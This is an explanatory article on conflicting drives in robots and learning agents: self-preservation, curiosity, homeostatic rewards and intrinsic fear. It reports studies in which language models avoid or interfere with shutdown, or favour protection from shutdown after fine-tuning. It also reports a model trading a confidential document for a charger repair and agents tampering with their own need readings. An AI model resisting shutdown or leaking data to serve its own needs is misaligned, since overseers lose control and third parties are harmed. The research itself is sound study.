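# Self-preservation, curiosity and ethical constraints as conflicting drives in robots and artificial agents

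## What drives are and why they conflict

Robots and software agents that work without constant supervision often act on drives. A drive is an internal quantity that pushes an agent towards one kind of behaviour, more strongly the further a need is from being met. A designer might give a robot one drive to keep its battery charged, another to avoid damage, and another to investigate anything unfamiliar. These drives compete for the robot's body and time, and any of them can conflict with the interests of people nearby.

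Suppose an inspection robot is patrolling an office building at night, with its battery at 15 percent and its charger two corridors away. On the way to the charger, it passes an open door to a room missing from its map. A cleaner on a ladder in the same corridor has asked it to keep its lamp on a ceiling panel for a few minutes. The drive for charge favours going straight to the dock, even if that means squeezing past the ladder. The drive for novelty favours exploring the room, which may contain a leak or hot cable of the kind the robot is there to find. Doing right by the cleaner means staying put with the lamp on, or at least keeping clear of the ladder. These conflict because the robot can't go to the dock, explore the room and light the panel at the same time.

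Designers usually treat the cleaner's claim on the robot as an ethical constraint rather than a drive. An ethical constraint limits what a robot may do to people, or allow to happen to them, while pursuing its other aims. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are a famous example.

### How an agent learns what an action is worth

An agent is a robot or program that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Many agents learn their policy from reward, a number they receive after each action and try to make large over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on this kind of learning, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot distinguishes only two battery levels, high and low. On a high battery, it can search for cans or wait for someone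 to bring it one. On a low battery, it can also go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, in which case a person has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors and sensors as part of the agent's environment, because they define the agent as only the part that makes decisions. On this view, a learning agent protects its body only to the extent that doing so increases its reward.

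That distance depends partly on discounting, the practice of counting later rewards for less. The designer picks a factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by it once for every step after the first. With γ = 0.9, a reward due on the twentieth step is worth about 0.14 of its full value. A rescue that far off is then worth about 0.4 of a can, so a single can within reach outweighs it. With γ = 0.99, the same rescue is worth nearly 2.5 cans.

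The agent does not know any of these sums in advance. It keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and corrects the estimate after every try. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give the rule for one well-known method, Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

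Here Q(s,a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, r is the reward the agent just received, and s′ is the next situation. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time.

Suppose the can collector's battery is low, and its estimates are 2.0 for searching and 1.9 for going home. It searches, the battery dies, and it receives a reward of −3. A person then carries the robot back and charges it to high, where its best action has an estimate of 4.0. With γ = 0.9, the search was worth −3 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 0.6, which is 1.4 below its estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate drops by a tenth of that difference, to 1.86, which is now lower than the estimate for going home.

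A single bad search, which may have been a fluke, has reversed the ranking. If the robot always takes the top-ranked action, it will not search on a low battery again, so it will never learn how often such searches end in a rescue. The remedy is exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them, and giving up some reward in the meantime. But an agent that explores all the time makes little use of what it has learned.

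### Where self-preservation comes from

Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps an agent intact and running, whatever causes it. The can collector shows how easily it can appear or disappear. If the penalty for a rescue is zero in Sutton and Barto's model, going home is never better than searching, because a robot that runs its battery flat gets recharged anyway and may collect another can first. If the penalty stays at zero but each rescue takes a hundred steps, the robot again has a reason to guard its battery, because it can't collect cans while stranded. This happens even though nobody has put any value on its survival.

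The same behaviour can have different causes. The most obvious is that a designer built it in. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "need" for a motivation that the designer hardwires, such as having a sufficiently charged battery. In *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (2017), a measure of total risk triggers protective behaviours, such as fleeing, in a simulated rover with a delivery to make. The robot in *Real-time Emotion Appraisal with Circumplex Model for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) has a motive that its designers named "Self Preservation". It switches on when a person comes too close, and the robot then tries to draw attention to the threat, which is the person, until they move back to a safe distance. Because such a motive is in the program, the designer can weaken it,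 raise the level of risk that triggers it, or remove it.

After enough updates like the one above, the can collector has a learned habit of going home when its battery is low, although no line of its program contains a rule about recharging. If the office later makes rescues quick and free, the old estimates persist until new experience gradually changes them.

Language models can pick up such habits from human text, which includes many accounts of machines resisting their makers. To test how much this matters, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would always serve many different goals. A model trained on ordinary web text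 chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 percent. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, reduced it to 9 percent.

Those documents covered the same situations as the questions, so a better test is a second set of questions for which the researchers wrote no documents. On that set, the added documents cut the rate from 40 percent to 6 percent. The scenarios also deal with deception and flattery, so the figures measure a general tendency that includes self-preservation. Still, they are good evidence that stories about AI affect what a model does when it plays the part of an AI.

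Such habits can also arise as a side effect of training for something else. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious, and it also came to favour protection from shutdown. In all these cases, designers can try to change the habits through further training with different text or different rewards.

Finally, an agent may protect itself purely as a means to some other goal. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, uses the case of a chess program whose only purpose is to win. Switching it off mid-game would stop it from winning, so a capable enough program has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without feelings or a survival instinct. Some theorists argue that almost any goal gives an agent such a reason. Because the program has no survival drive to delete, Chin argues that the designer has to change the incentives instead: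 the goal, the information the agent receives, the actions open to it, or the supervision around it. For the can collector with the slow rescue, a faster rescue would help more than any change to its motives.

These causes are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Language models have sometimes interfered with a shutdown that was due in the middle of a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the interference vanished when the instructions made it clear that shutdown took priority, and also when the shutdown came after the task was complete. A standing drive to survive should have shown up in both cases, so the result suggests that the models interfered in order to finish the task, or were confused about which instruction mattered more. A critic replied that the models may well have reasoned that staying on is useful, and merely given the explicit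 instruction more weight. If so, each new instruction fixes one case and leaves the reasoning in place for the next. Neither side needs an inbuilt survival drive to explain what happened, but they disagree about how much a clearer instruction fixes.

Behavior that begins as a means to an end can also become a habit. Chin relays a suggestion from Palisade Research, a group that runs shutdown tests on language models, that because training on mathematics and coding problems rewards right answers, it may also reward working around obstacles. An agent trained this way might sidestep a shutdown without weighing its options at the time. A designer would then have to change the training as well as the situation.

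### Why designers want drives that clash

Designers give robots a self-preservation drive because robots are expensive, and one that breaks down or runs out of power does no work until somebody fetches it. Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, name three needs a robot must meet to last: energy, maintenance and physical integrity. For integrity, they propose a "pain" value that rises when, for instance, the current in a motor reaches a level that could damage it.

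Curiosity addresses a different problem. The designer of a robot for unfamiliar places cannot list all its goals in advance, because they depend on the place. The robot needs to keep its battery charged in any building, but it must discover where the sockets are. Romero and colleagues point out that the places that satisfy a need are usually few and separated by wide areas that offer nothing. A robot driven only by the need to charge would have little to guide it across those areas. A drive towards novelty gives it something to pursue wherever it is, and it finds the sockets as it explores.

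Curiosity serves self-preservation in the long run, but at any particular moment the two conflict, because exploring drains the battery and takes the robot to places where it may be damaged. The conflict is also uneven. The drive to recharge stops when the battery is full, but a drive for novelty usually persists because there is always something else to look at.

People add a further complication because neither self-preservation nor curiosity takes them into account. A measure of novelty, for example, treats a stranger's bag only as an object with unknown contents. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that a robot exploring out of curiosity alone might search someone's bag, break fragile objects while handling them, or enter a forbidden room.

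### Mistakes that are final, or that someone else pays for

Learning by trial and error works only if the learner survives its errors. The can collector that runs out of battery loses 3 points, recharges and has a better estimate for next time, but a robot that wrecks itself can't use what it learned.

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) found a mild version of this in *Butter-Bench*, where they put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. At first the models would steer it down stairs. They began to avoid stairs once the researchers told them that the robot had wheels. But when one model moved closer to a staircase to photograph it and warn people about it, clumsy control sent the robot over the edge, even though the model's aim was considerate and it had been told about the wheels. The researchers add that nobody could list every such physical limit in advance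 for a more complex machine.

Some errors harm other people instead of the robot. A reward includes only what the designer thought to put in it. Sutton and Barto mention that one might give the can collector a negative reward for bumping into things or being yelled at. Suppose a designer sets the penalty for knocking into a person at 5. The robot then comes out ahead if a collision gets it six cans, though the person never agreed to that trade. If the designer leaves the penalty out, the collision doesn't lower the robot's reward at all. Discounting worsens the problem when harm takes time to show, because a late penalty counts for little when the robot chooses what to do.

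Sharrock and colleagues also tested a conflict between the robot's need and other people's interests. They let the battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered a repair in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. The document listed employees whom the company was about to dismiss, and who stood to lose if it was shared. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but gave the laptop's exact location. The researchers suspect that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, so the exchange is weak evidence that a low battery corrupts a model's judgement.

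### Fear, curiosity and pain as names for functions

Engineers in this field often use words for feelings to describe what a mechanism does. A fear signal is a number that rises when an agent predicts danger and that lowers the value of continuing. A curiosity reward is one the agent gives itself for novelty, prediction error or progress in learning. Moerland and colleagues, who surveyed 52 papers on emotion in learning agents, similarly treat emotions as influences on motivation and the choice of action. Designers compute these emotions from quantities the agent already has, such as its estimates of value. This usage leaves open whether the agent feels anything.

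A robot can also produce the language of fear without having a signal that functions as fear. During early work on *Butter-Bench*, the robot's battery was running down and its charging dock failed. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model in control at the time, produced pages of theatrical text, including a mock therapy session for a patient with "docking anxiety". The set-up consisted of a language model, a battery reading of 19 percent and a docking command that kept failing, with no fear signal in the engineering sense. Newer models did not react this way; Claude Sonnet 4 went no further than using extra capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

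## Self-sustenance as a set of needs to keep in range

Self-sustenance is the part of self-preservation that secures energy, a safe temperature and repair. A common way to build it is to give the robot a short list of needs and a method for working out which action would ease them most. The *Butter-Bench* set-up did not turn the robot's battery reading into a drive.

### From a reading to a drive

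The designer first chooses internal variables that describe the state of the robot's body. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which proposes this kind of self-regulation for AI systems, suggests energy, heat load and strain on the actuators, the motors that move the body. The designer then gives each variable a preferred range or a set point, the value the robot should maintain. The variables drift as the battery drains and the motors heat up from walking, and the program tracks them. A need is the gap between a variable and its set point, and the program computes the drive from that gap.

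*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes two ways an agent can respond to a gap between its current state and its set point. In one, it corrects both excesses and shortages. In the other, it corrects only shortages, on the grounds that an animal that has eaten enough doesn't try to make itself hungry again. The two-sided version suits temperature, since batteries work badly in the cold as well as the heat, while the one-sided version suits charge.

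The designer also has to put the needs on a common scale, because a percentage of charge and a degree of heat can't be compared directly. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* (Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues, 2020) converts each gap into a number between 0 and 1, then applies an urgency curve so that values near the physical limits count for more than values near the set point.

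### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined needs of this kind with learning from reward. They were writing about animals, and homeostasis is the biologist's word for holding internal conditions steady, but the mathematics applies equally to a robot. They treat the whole internal state as a point in space, with one dimension for each variable, and define the total drive D as its distance from the set points:

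$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

Here h with a star is the set point of variable i, h without one is its value at time t, and m and n are numbers that the modeller picks. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

When m = n = 2, D is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) states this case correctly, but the original paper's statement of it contains a small error.

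Suppose a robot's battery is 30 units short and its temperature is 40 units too high. Its drive is √(30² + 40²) = 50. It can charge fully, which raises its temperature by 5 units, or rest, which lowers it by 20. Charging would leave the battery full and the temperature 45 too high, reducing the drive to 45 for a reward of 5. Resting would leave the battery 30 short and the temperature 20 too high, reducing the drive to about 36 for a reward of about 14. So the robot rests first. It then charges, because charging would lower the drive to 25, while a second rest would lower it only to 30.

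Which action comes first depends on the scale. If the designer had counted each degree of heat as half as many units, the temperature would start 20 units too high and the drive would be 36. Charging would lower the drive to 22.5, while resting would lower it only to about 32, so the robot would charge first.

Picking the largest immediate reward can go wrong when an action has delayed effects, so the agent learns long-run values from these rewards, for instance by Q-learning. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that makes its discounted rewards as large as possible also makes its discounted deviations as small as possible. Each reward is one drive minus the next, so for any route that ends at the set points,

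$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive is fixed, so the agent can only increase the left side by shrinking the sum of deviations on the right. This works only with discounting, because if γ = 1, the last term vanishes and every route to the set points earns the same total, including one that nearly overheats the robot. In the example, resting, charging and resting again takes the drive from 50 to 5, and so does charging followed by two rests. Both earn 45 without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 40.1 and the second 39.2. Discounting therefore makes this agent attend to its needs promptly, though it can also make a can collector give too little weight to a distant rescue.

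Measuring drive as a distance also makes the needs interact. The full charge in the example is worth 5 to the overheated robot, but it would be worth 25 to a robot at the right temperature. Keramati and Gutkin point to the same pattern in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

Because the agent learns long-run values, it can also act before a need arises. In one of their simulations, a cue came before a forced drop in temperature, and the agent learned to warm itself at the cue, even though this pushed its temperature above the set point for a while. Animals that received alcohol after a cue for eight days responded similarly. The alcohol chilled them less and less, and when the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A robot could likewise learn to cool its motors before a steep climb. Yoshida and colleagues add that such an agent will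 sometimes let one need get worse for a time because this leads to smaller deviations overall.

These results hold only while the reward tracks the needs. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus for tasty food, and the simulated animal settled above its set point. A designer who adds a bonus for docking similarly risks building a robot that keeps returning to the charger even when its battery is full.

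Keramati and Gutkin also tested whether such an agent survives while learning by trial and error. They started it 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge of the value of its actions. Each action moved it one unit closer or further away. In a million steps it never went beyond 40 units, and among 100,000 such agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. The agents stayed within bounds because they could undo every step and because each step away reduced their reward. This is a reasonable model of a slowly draining battery, but not of a staircase, where one wrong step can cause a fall that the robot can't undo.

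Most robots have a job as well as needs. *Interoceptive machine framework* combines the two by taking the reward for the task and subtracting a penalty for the deviations, multiplied by a weight λ. This is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain on one aim can outweigh a loss on another. Suppose a can-collecting robot is overheating, with a deviation penalty of 50, and could pick up one can, worth 1, at every step. With λ = 0.01 it loses 0.5 a step and still gains overall by continuing to work, but with λ = 0.1 it loses 5 a step and does better to cool down.

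### Dithering between two needs

A simpler robot might skip the distance formula and always serve its most urgent need. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof that this rule is the best possible if switching between needs takes no time. The rule can be fatal for a robot that has to travel between a charger and a cooling bay, because each switch takes time.

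Suppose the two places are ten steps apart. Each need grows by 1 unit per step, except at the place that serves it, where it falls by 5 per step. The robot is at the charger with a charge need of 40 and a cooling need of 39. After one step of charging, the needs are 35 and 40, so cooling is now more urgent and the robot leaves. It reaches the bay with needs of 45 and 50, cools for one step, and heads back because charge is more urgent again. When it arrives, its needs are 56 and 55. Each round trip adds 16 to both needs, so the robot will break down after many visits to both places.

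This is dithering, in which an agent keeps switching between needs and satisfies none of them enough to survive. Persistence prevents it. If the same robot stays at each place until it has fully met the need, it returns to the charger with needs of only 32 and 10.

One way to get persistence is to let the needs inhibit each other. Marshall and colleagues modelled an animal that alternates between food and water and acts on whichever motivation is stronger. Each motivation v depends on its own deficit x and on the other motivation:

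$$\dot v_1 = c_1\dot x_1 + c_2x_1 + c_3v_1 + c_4v_2$$

The dots mark rates of change. When c₃ is negative, a motivation fades with time. When c₄ is negative, each motivation reduces the other. Once the animal is eating, its motivation to eat suppresses its motivation to drink, so becoming slightly more thirsty than hungry no longer makes it switch to drinking.

The researchers varied the travel time and the risk of interruption over a tenfold range. In every combination, the settings that left the smallest deficits had mutual inhibition stronger than the fading. The benefit was modest, since the best and worst settings differed by a little over 12 percent on average. But the model kept deficits from growing while the animal was elsewhere, so dithering could waste its time but not kill it. Dithering is riskier for a robot whose battery keeps draining.

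Engineers often use hysteresis for the same purpose. Under such a rule, the robot changes activity only when the other need leads by a clear margin, and a small change back does not reverse the decision. Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues get this effect from a landscape with two wells, one for each activity. The agent's motivation is like a ball that rolls downhill and settles in one of them. With the wells at positions 0 and 1, the height of the landscape at position ρ is

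$$V(\rho)=\rho^2(1-\rho)^2+a\rho^2+b(1-\rho)^2$$

where a is the drive for the first activity and b is the drive for the second. Suppose the ball is in the first well and a is zero. As b grows, the first well becomes shallower, but the ball stays there until b reaches 1/8 and the well disappears. It then rolls into the second well, and stays there even if b drops slightly below 1/8 again. Random jolts, which the researchers call arousal, can also knock the ball out of a well, so the agent sometimes switches activity when its needs have not changed.

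The scheme works poorly when two drives are strong and equal, because the wells merge into one halfway between the activities and the agent dithers. The researchers simulated an agent whose food lay in a cold region. It set out for the food and turned back several times, completing the trip only when it was hungry enough. The two wells had merged for part of the run. So persistence can fail when both needs are severe, which is when failure is most dangerous to the robot. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't compare the agent's survival with that of an agent following a simpler rule.

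### Survival trials with a physical robot

In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) tested persistence on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an arena two metres square. The program simulated two needs, energy and hydration, and each deficit grew by 0.4 units per second. The robot "died" when either deficit reached 100. Red balls counted as food and green balls as drink, and each bite lowered the matching deficit by 10. A robot that started with both deficits at 20 and found nothing would die after 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

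The robot acted on the stronger of two motivations, each given by

$$\text{motivation}=\text{deficit}+\text{deficit}\times\alpha\times\text{cue}$$

The cue is the apparent size of the largest matching ball in view, and α determines how much seeing the ball adds to the motivation. Suppose the robot is eating, with a food deficit of 45, a drink deficit of 55, a food cue of 1 and no drink in sight. With α = 0.1, its motivation to eat is 49.5, so it leaves to look for drink. With α = 0.35, its motivation to eat is about 61, so it continues eating.

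Lewis and Cañamero use "pleasure" for whatever sets α. They compared three fixed levels of pleasure with a simulated hormone that rose when a deficit started to fall, as it did at each bite, and then lost half its excess every 3.3 seconds. They ran each setting ten times in each of two arenas, for up to six minutes per run. The easy arena had plenty of food and drink in plain view. In the divided arena, a box separated the food from the drink and blocked the robot's view. Discomfort is measured from 0 to 100, where 100 means death.

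| Pleasure setting | Mean discomfort, easy arena | Mean discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in 10 runs, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, α = 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Medium, α = 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| High, α = 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Varying with the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robot died in the easy arena, where more pleasure made the robot more comfortable. In the divided arena, the robot with low pleasure left each ball too soon, and both deficits climbed until it died. High pleasure gave the lowest average discomfort but twice as many deaths as medium pleasure. Average comfort is a poor guide to survival because a robot that lingers over its smaller need keeps its average discomfort down while the larger need rises towards the limit, and a single need at the limit is enough to kill it. With only ten runs per setting, the gap between nine deaths and two is unlikely to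 be due to chance, but the gaps among two, four and five could well be.

The hormone did not improve survival, though the researchers had not tuned it. It did separate two behaviours that a fixed α links. With a high fixed α, the robot stays with what it is consuming, which is useful, but it also turns aside for any ball it passes, which wastes time on the way to something it needs more. The hormone is high only just after a bite, so it encourages the robot to stay without encouraging detours.

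In a third experiment, the researchers made drink scarce, with two green balls for drink and six red ones for food. They gave some robots an extra burst of hormone for either eating or drinking, whether or not the robot needed it. Four of ten robots died without the extra pleasure, three died when it came from the plentiful food, and one died when it came from the scarce drink. Pleasure in drinking kept the robot at the green balls for longer, so it started its next long search with more in reserve. These numbers are also small, but they fit that explanation.

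### Reading the needs, and tampering with them

Lewis and Cañamero's robot always had exact readings of its deficits. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to estimate them from unreliable readings. The agent lived on a small grid with food and water, and it survived a trial if it lasted 60 steps. Its four internal channels, three for needs and one that carried nothing useful, shared a fixed budget of accuracy. When the budget was divided evenly, each reading was correct 65 percent of the time. Favouring the need the agent believed to be most urgent raised that reading's accuracy to 90 percent and lowered the others to about 57 percent.

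Measuring the most urgent need more accurately than the others raised survival from 20 percent to 41 percent across 11 layouts. A planner that knew exactly how the grid worked survived about 66 percent of the time. Favouring the least urgent need did worse than spreading accuracy evenly, so the benefit came from where the agent directed its accuracy. Designing a drive for a robot with limited sensing therefore involves an extra step, since the robot has to decide which need to measure well before it can decide which to serve. The method depends on the agent having a fairly good idea of its needs, and a robot that badly misjudged them could end up measuring the wrong one most accurately.

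The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) have vulnerable bodies, which means that when their needs go unmet, they become less able to meet them. For example, a low battery slows a robot on its way to the charger. Some researchers expect vulnerable robots to develop empathy.

A drive also depends on the agent being unable to directly change the readings of its needs. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when it can. Simulated agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They had three needs, which they could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, and opening or closing a door. They earned a reward equal to the fall in drive, plus a reward for reaching the goal. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

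The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it, even though reaching the goal would have earned them more than resetting alone. The rewards for relief add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode, however often it reset them. The best routes that Metoyer found used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, for a total of at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7 and moved almost at random. With their needs already near zero, they probably got too little reward from keys and doors to learn what those were for.

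The needs in this experiment stood for steps in a task, so the agents could neglect them and survive. A robot that learned to recalibrate its battery gauge to read full would have little drive to recharge, even as its battery ran down. Metoyer also tried penalizing the agents for each reset. A penalty of 0.01 got them to do the task in only 3 of 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.1, still a small fraction of the reward for reaching the goal, worked in all 20.

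## Fear as a learned prediction of danger

The drives described so far respond to readings that change gradually, such as battery charge. With falls and collisions, every internal reading can be normal until the moment of impact, so to avoid them an agent has to predict danger from what it observes. The purpose of a fear signal is to do this.

### Why a large penalty is not enough

A simpler idea is to attach a very large penalty to any catastrophe and let the agent learn from it. This can work for an agent like the can collector, whose estimates fit in a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation. An entry changes only when the agent tries that action again in that situation, so the low estimate for a fatal action stays low.

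A robot with a camera meets too many situations to list in a table. Designers often give such agents a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action from what the agent observes. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that these agents return to disasters they had already learned to avoid. All the estimates depend on the same weights, which training keeps adjusting to fit a store of past steps, often only recent ones. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, the records of it drop out of the store. Updates for other situations can then raise the estimate for the fatal action, and the error is not corrected until the agent has the same accident again.

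A larger penalty doesn't help, because it affects the network only while a record of the accident is in the store. Keeping every record doesn't help much either. If an agent has had 50 accidents in 10 million steps and trains on random batches of 32 steps, an accident turns up about once in 6,250 batches.

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves up or down by 0.01 at each step, with some random noise. The reward is the player's height, and the player dies by going off either end. The simple rule of moving down when above a certain height and up when below it solves the problem. The DQN soon found a good policy, but with further training it came to climb everywhere, even at the edge. The reward rises all the way to the drop, so in data without records of falls, higher always looks better.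 The researchers compare this to a robot barber that earns approval for an ever closer shave.

### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, which they called intrinsic fear, was a second network that learns only to recognise danger. The designer has to specify what counts as a catastrophe, but the agent needs to recognise one only after it has happened. The agent then puts the last few states before the catastrophe into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The number of states before the catastrophe that count as dangerous is the fear radius. With a radius of 5 and a fall on step 100, the five states before the fall go into the danger buffer.

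The second network, F, trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. For any state, it estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the fear radius. Because catastrophes are rare, the agent can keep every danger state, and half of F's training examples show danger no matter how long ago the last accident was.

This even split also makes F overestimate the danger. Suppose one state in a hundred leads to a catastrophe, and a certain view is equally common in both buffers. F will learn to output about 0.5 for that view, although the true probability is 0.01.

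The agent subtracts F from the target towards which it corrects its estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor λ sets the weight given to fear. (Lipton and colleagues omit γ from the printed target, although they include it when describing ordinary Q-learning.) If the next state is a catastrophe, the target is just r − λ.

Suppose an action earns no immediate reward, the discounted future value is 10, and F is 0.8. With a fear factor of 0.5, the target is 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, so the agent would still choose this action over a safe one worth 9. With a fear factor of 40, the target is 10 − 32 = −22, and the agent would choose almost any other action. The researchers raised the fear factor gradually from zero during training because this made learning more stable.

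### How much reward fear can cost

Subtracting fear changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so it could make the agent worse at its job. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task, π*, is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. Let π̃ be the best policy once fear is included, and let η be a policy's average reward per step, without any fear penalty. Then

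$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\tilde\pi) \le \lambda\varepsilon$$

The proof uses the facts that the fear penalty is at most λ and that π* incurs it on at most a fraction ε of its steps, so π* still earns at least η(π*) − λε after penalties. The policy π̃ must do at least as well after penalties, and its reward before penalties is no lower.

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, fear reduces the reward by at most 0.005 per step, which is negligible. With λ = 40, the limit is 0.4, a large part of the highest possible reward of 1. If ε is 0.025 and λ is still 40, the limit reaches 1 and is uninformative, since no policy can lose more than that. This may be a problem in Adventure Seeker, where the researchers set λ to 40, because the best rewards lie right beside the drop and the best policy may spend much of its time in the danger zone.

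The result also assumes that F is accurate and that the agent finds the best policy. A second theorem covers errors in F, and the loss they cause shrinks as examples accumulate. But its proof contains a constant of 3,200, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the agent has thousands of examples, even for the simplest kind of classifier. Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes, whereas a damage budget would.

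### Toy problems and Atari games

On Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept dying periodically. Showing the ordinary DQN its catastrophes more often during training did not improve it. The researchers concluded that the agent needs a warning zone around the catastrophe as well as a record of it.

The width of that zone affects how reliably agents survive in Cart-Pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. On the bad runs, F rose only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. On the better runs, F was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a graded warning. The researchers settled on a radius of 20.

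They then tested agents on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a fear factor of 0.5 and a radius of 5. In Asteroids, the agent with fear had higher scores and fewer deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, but the agent with fear learned quickly. An agent scores in Freeway only by completing a crossing, so the fear penalty gave it something to learn from before its first success.

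In Seaquest, the agent with fear scored more points than the ordinary DQN but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been sacrificing lives to score points. The target allows this because it is a weighted sum, and at a fear factor of 0.5 a catastrophe predicted with certainty lowers it by only half a point.

### Learning to fear death from examples

Intrinsic fear has to learn from accidents, and a real robot may not survive its first one. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) looked for a way an agent could learn fear without dying. They based their approach on how young animals learn from their parents what to fear.

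The "parent" in their experiment was a set of short recordings. In 38 of them, the agent took three actions towards a fatal area, and in another 38 it took three actions in other directions. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. As the agent explored, the network compared the agent's last three views with those in memory and estimated the probability that it was repeating the dangerous behaviour. If this probability passed a threshold, the agent received a penalty proportional to it. Using three views lets the network distinguish walking towards a road from just seeing one.

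The test was Sidewalk, a simulated task in which an agent must walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty or any other sign of what went wrong. Episodes last at most 150 steps, and each result is an average over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Kind of fear | Mean episode length | Mean fear penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 |
| Based on a single view | 60.8 | −29.6 |
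| Three views, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 |
| Three views, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 |
| Three views, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 |

None of these agents learned the task. Their average reward for reaching the goal was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that started from a known good policy. Episode length therefore measures how long the agents stayed out of the road, and an agent could score well without moving toward the goal. The middle threshold gave the longest episodes, 20 steps longer than with no fear. At the highest threshold, episodes were slightly shorter than with no fear. The gain at the middle threshold is the clearest of these differences, given only five runs and spreads of 7 to 11 steps in these four conditions.

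The agent that judged danger from a single view died soonest because it kept receiving penalties, losing about half a point per step. Over a full episode it would have lost more than 70 points, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. Stepping into the road stopped the penalties. A constant fear signal can therefore teach an agent to seek the danger it is supposed to avoid.

With a low threshold, the agent is penalised for anything that resembles danger even slightly. In one run at 0.25, it moved to a spot where the penalty was zero and kept away from anything like the recorded danger. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people treat harmless features of a situation as signs of a threat. They expected agents with low thresholds to live longest and reach the goal least often. But the lowest threshold did not give the longest episodes, and agents with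 it reached the goal more often than those with the middle one. The comparison with anxiety fits the agent's behaviour in the run at 0.25, but the averages don't show a threshold at which useful caution becomes anxiety. The researchers advise against using the method in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could lead to unexpected risk-taking.

### A social robot that avoided one visitor

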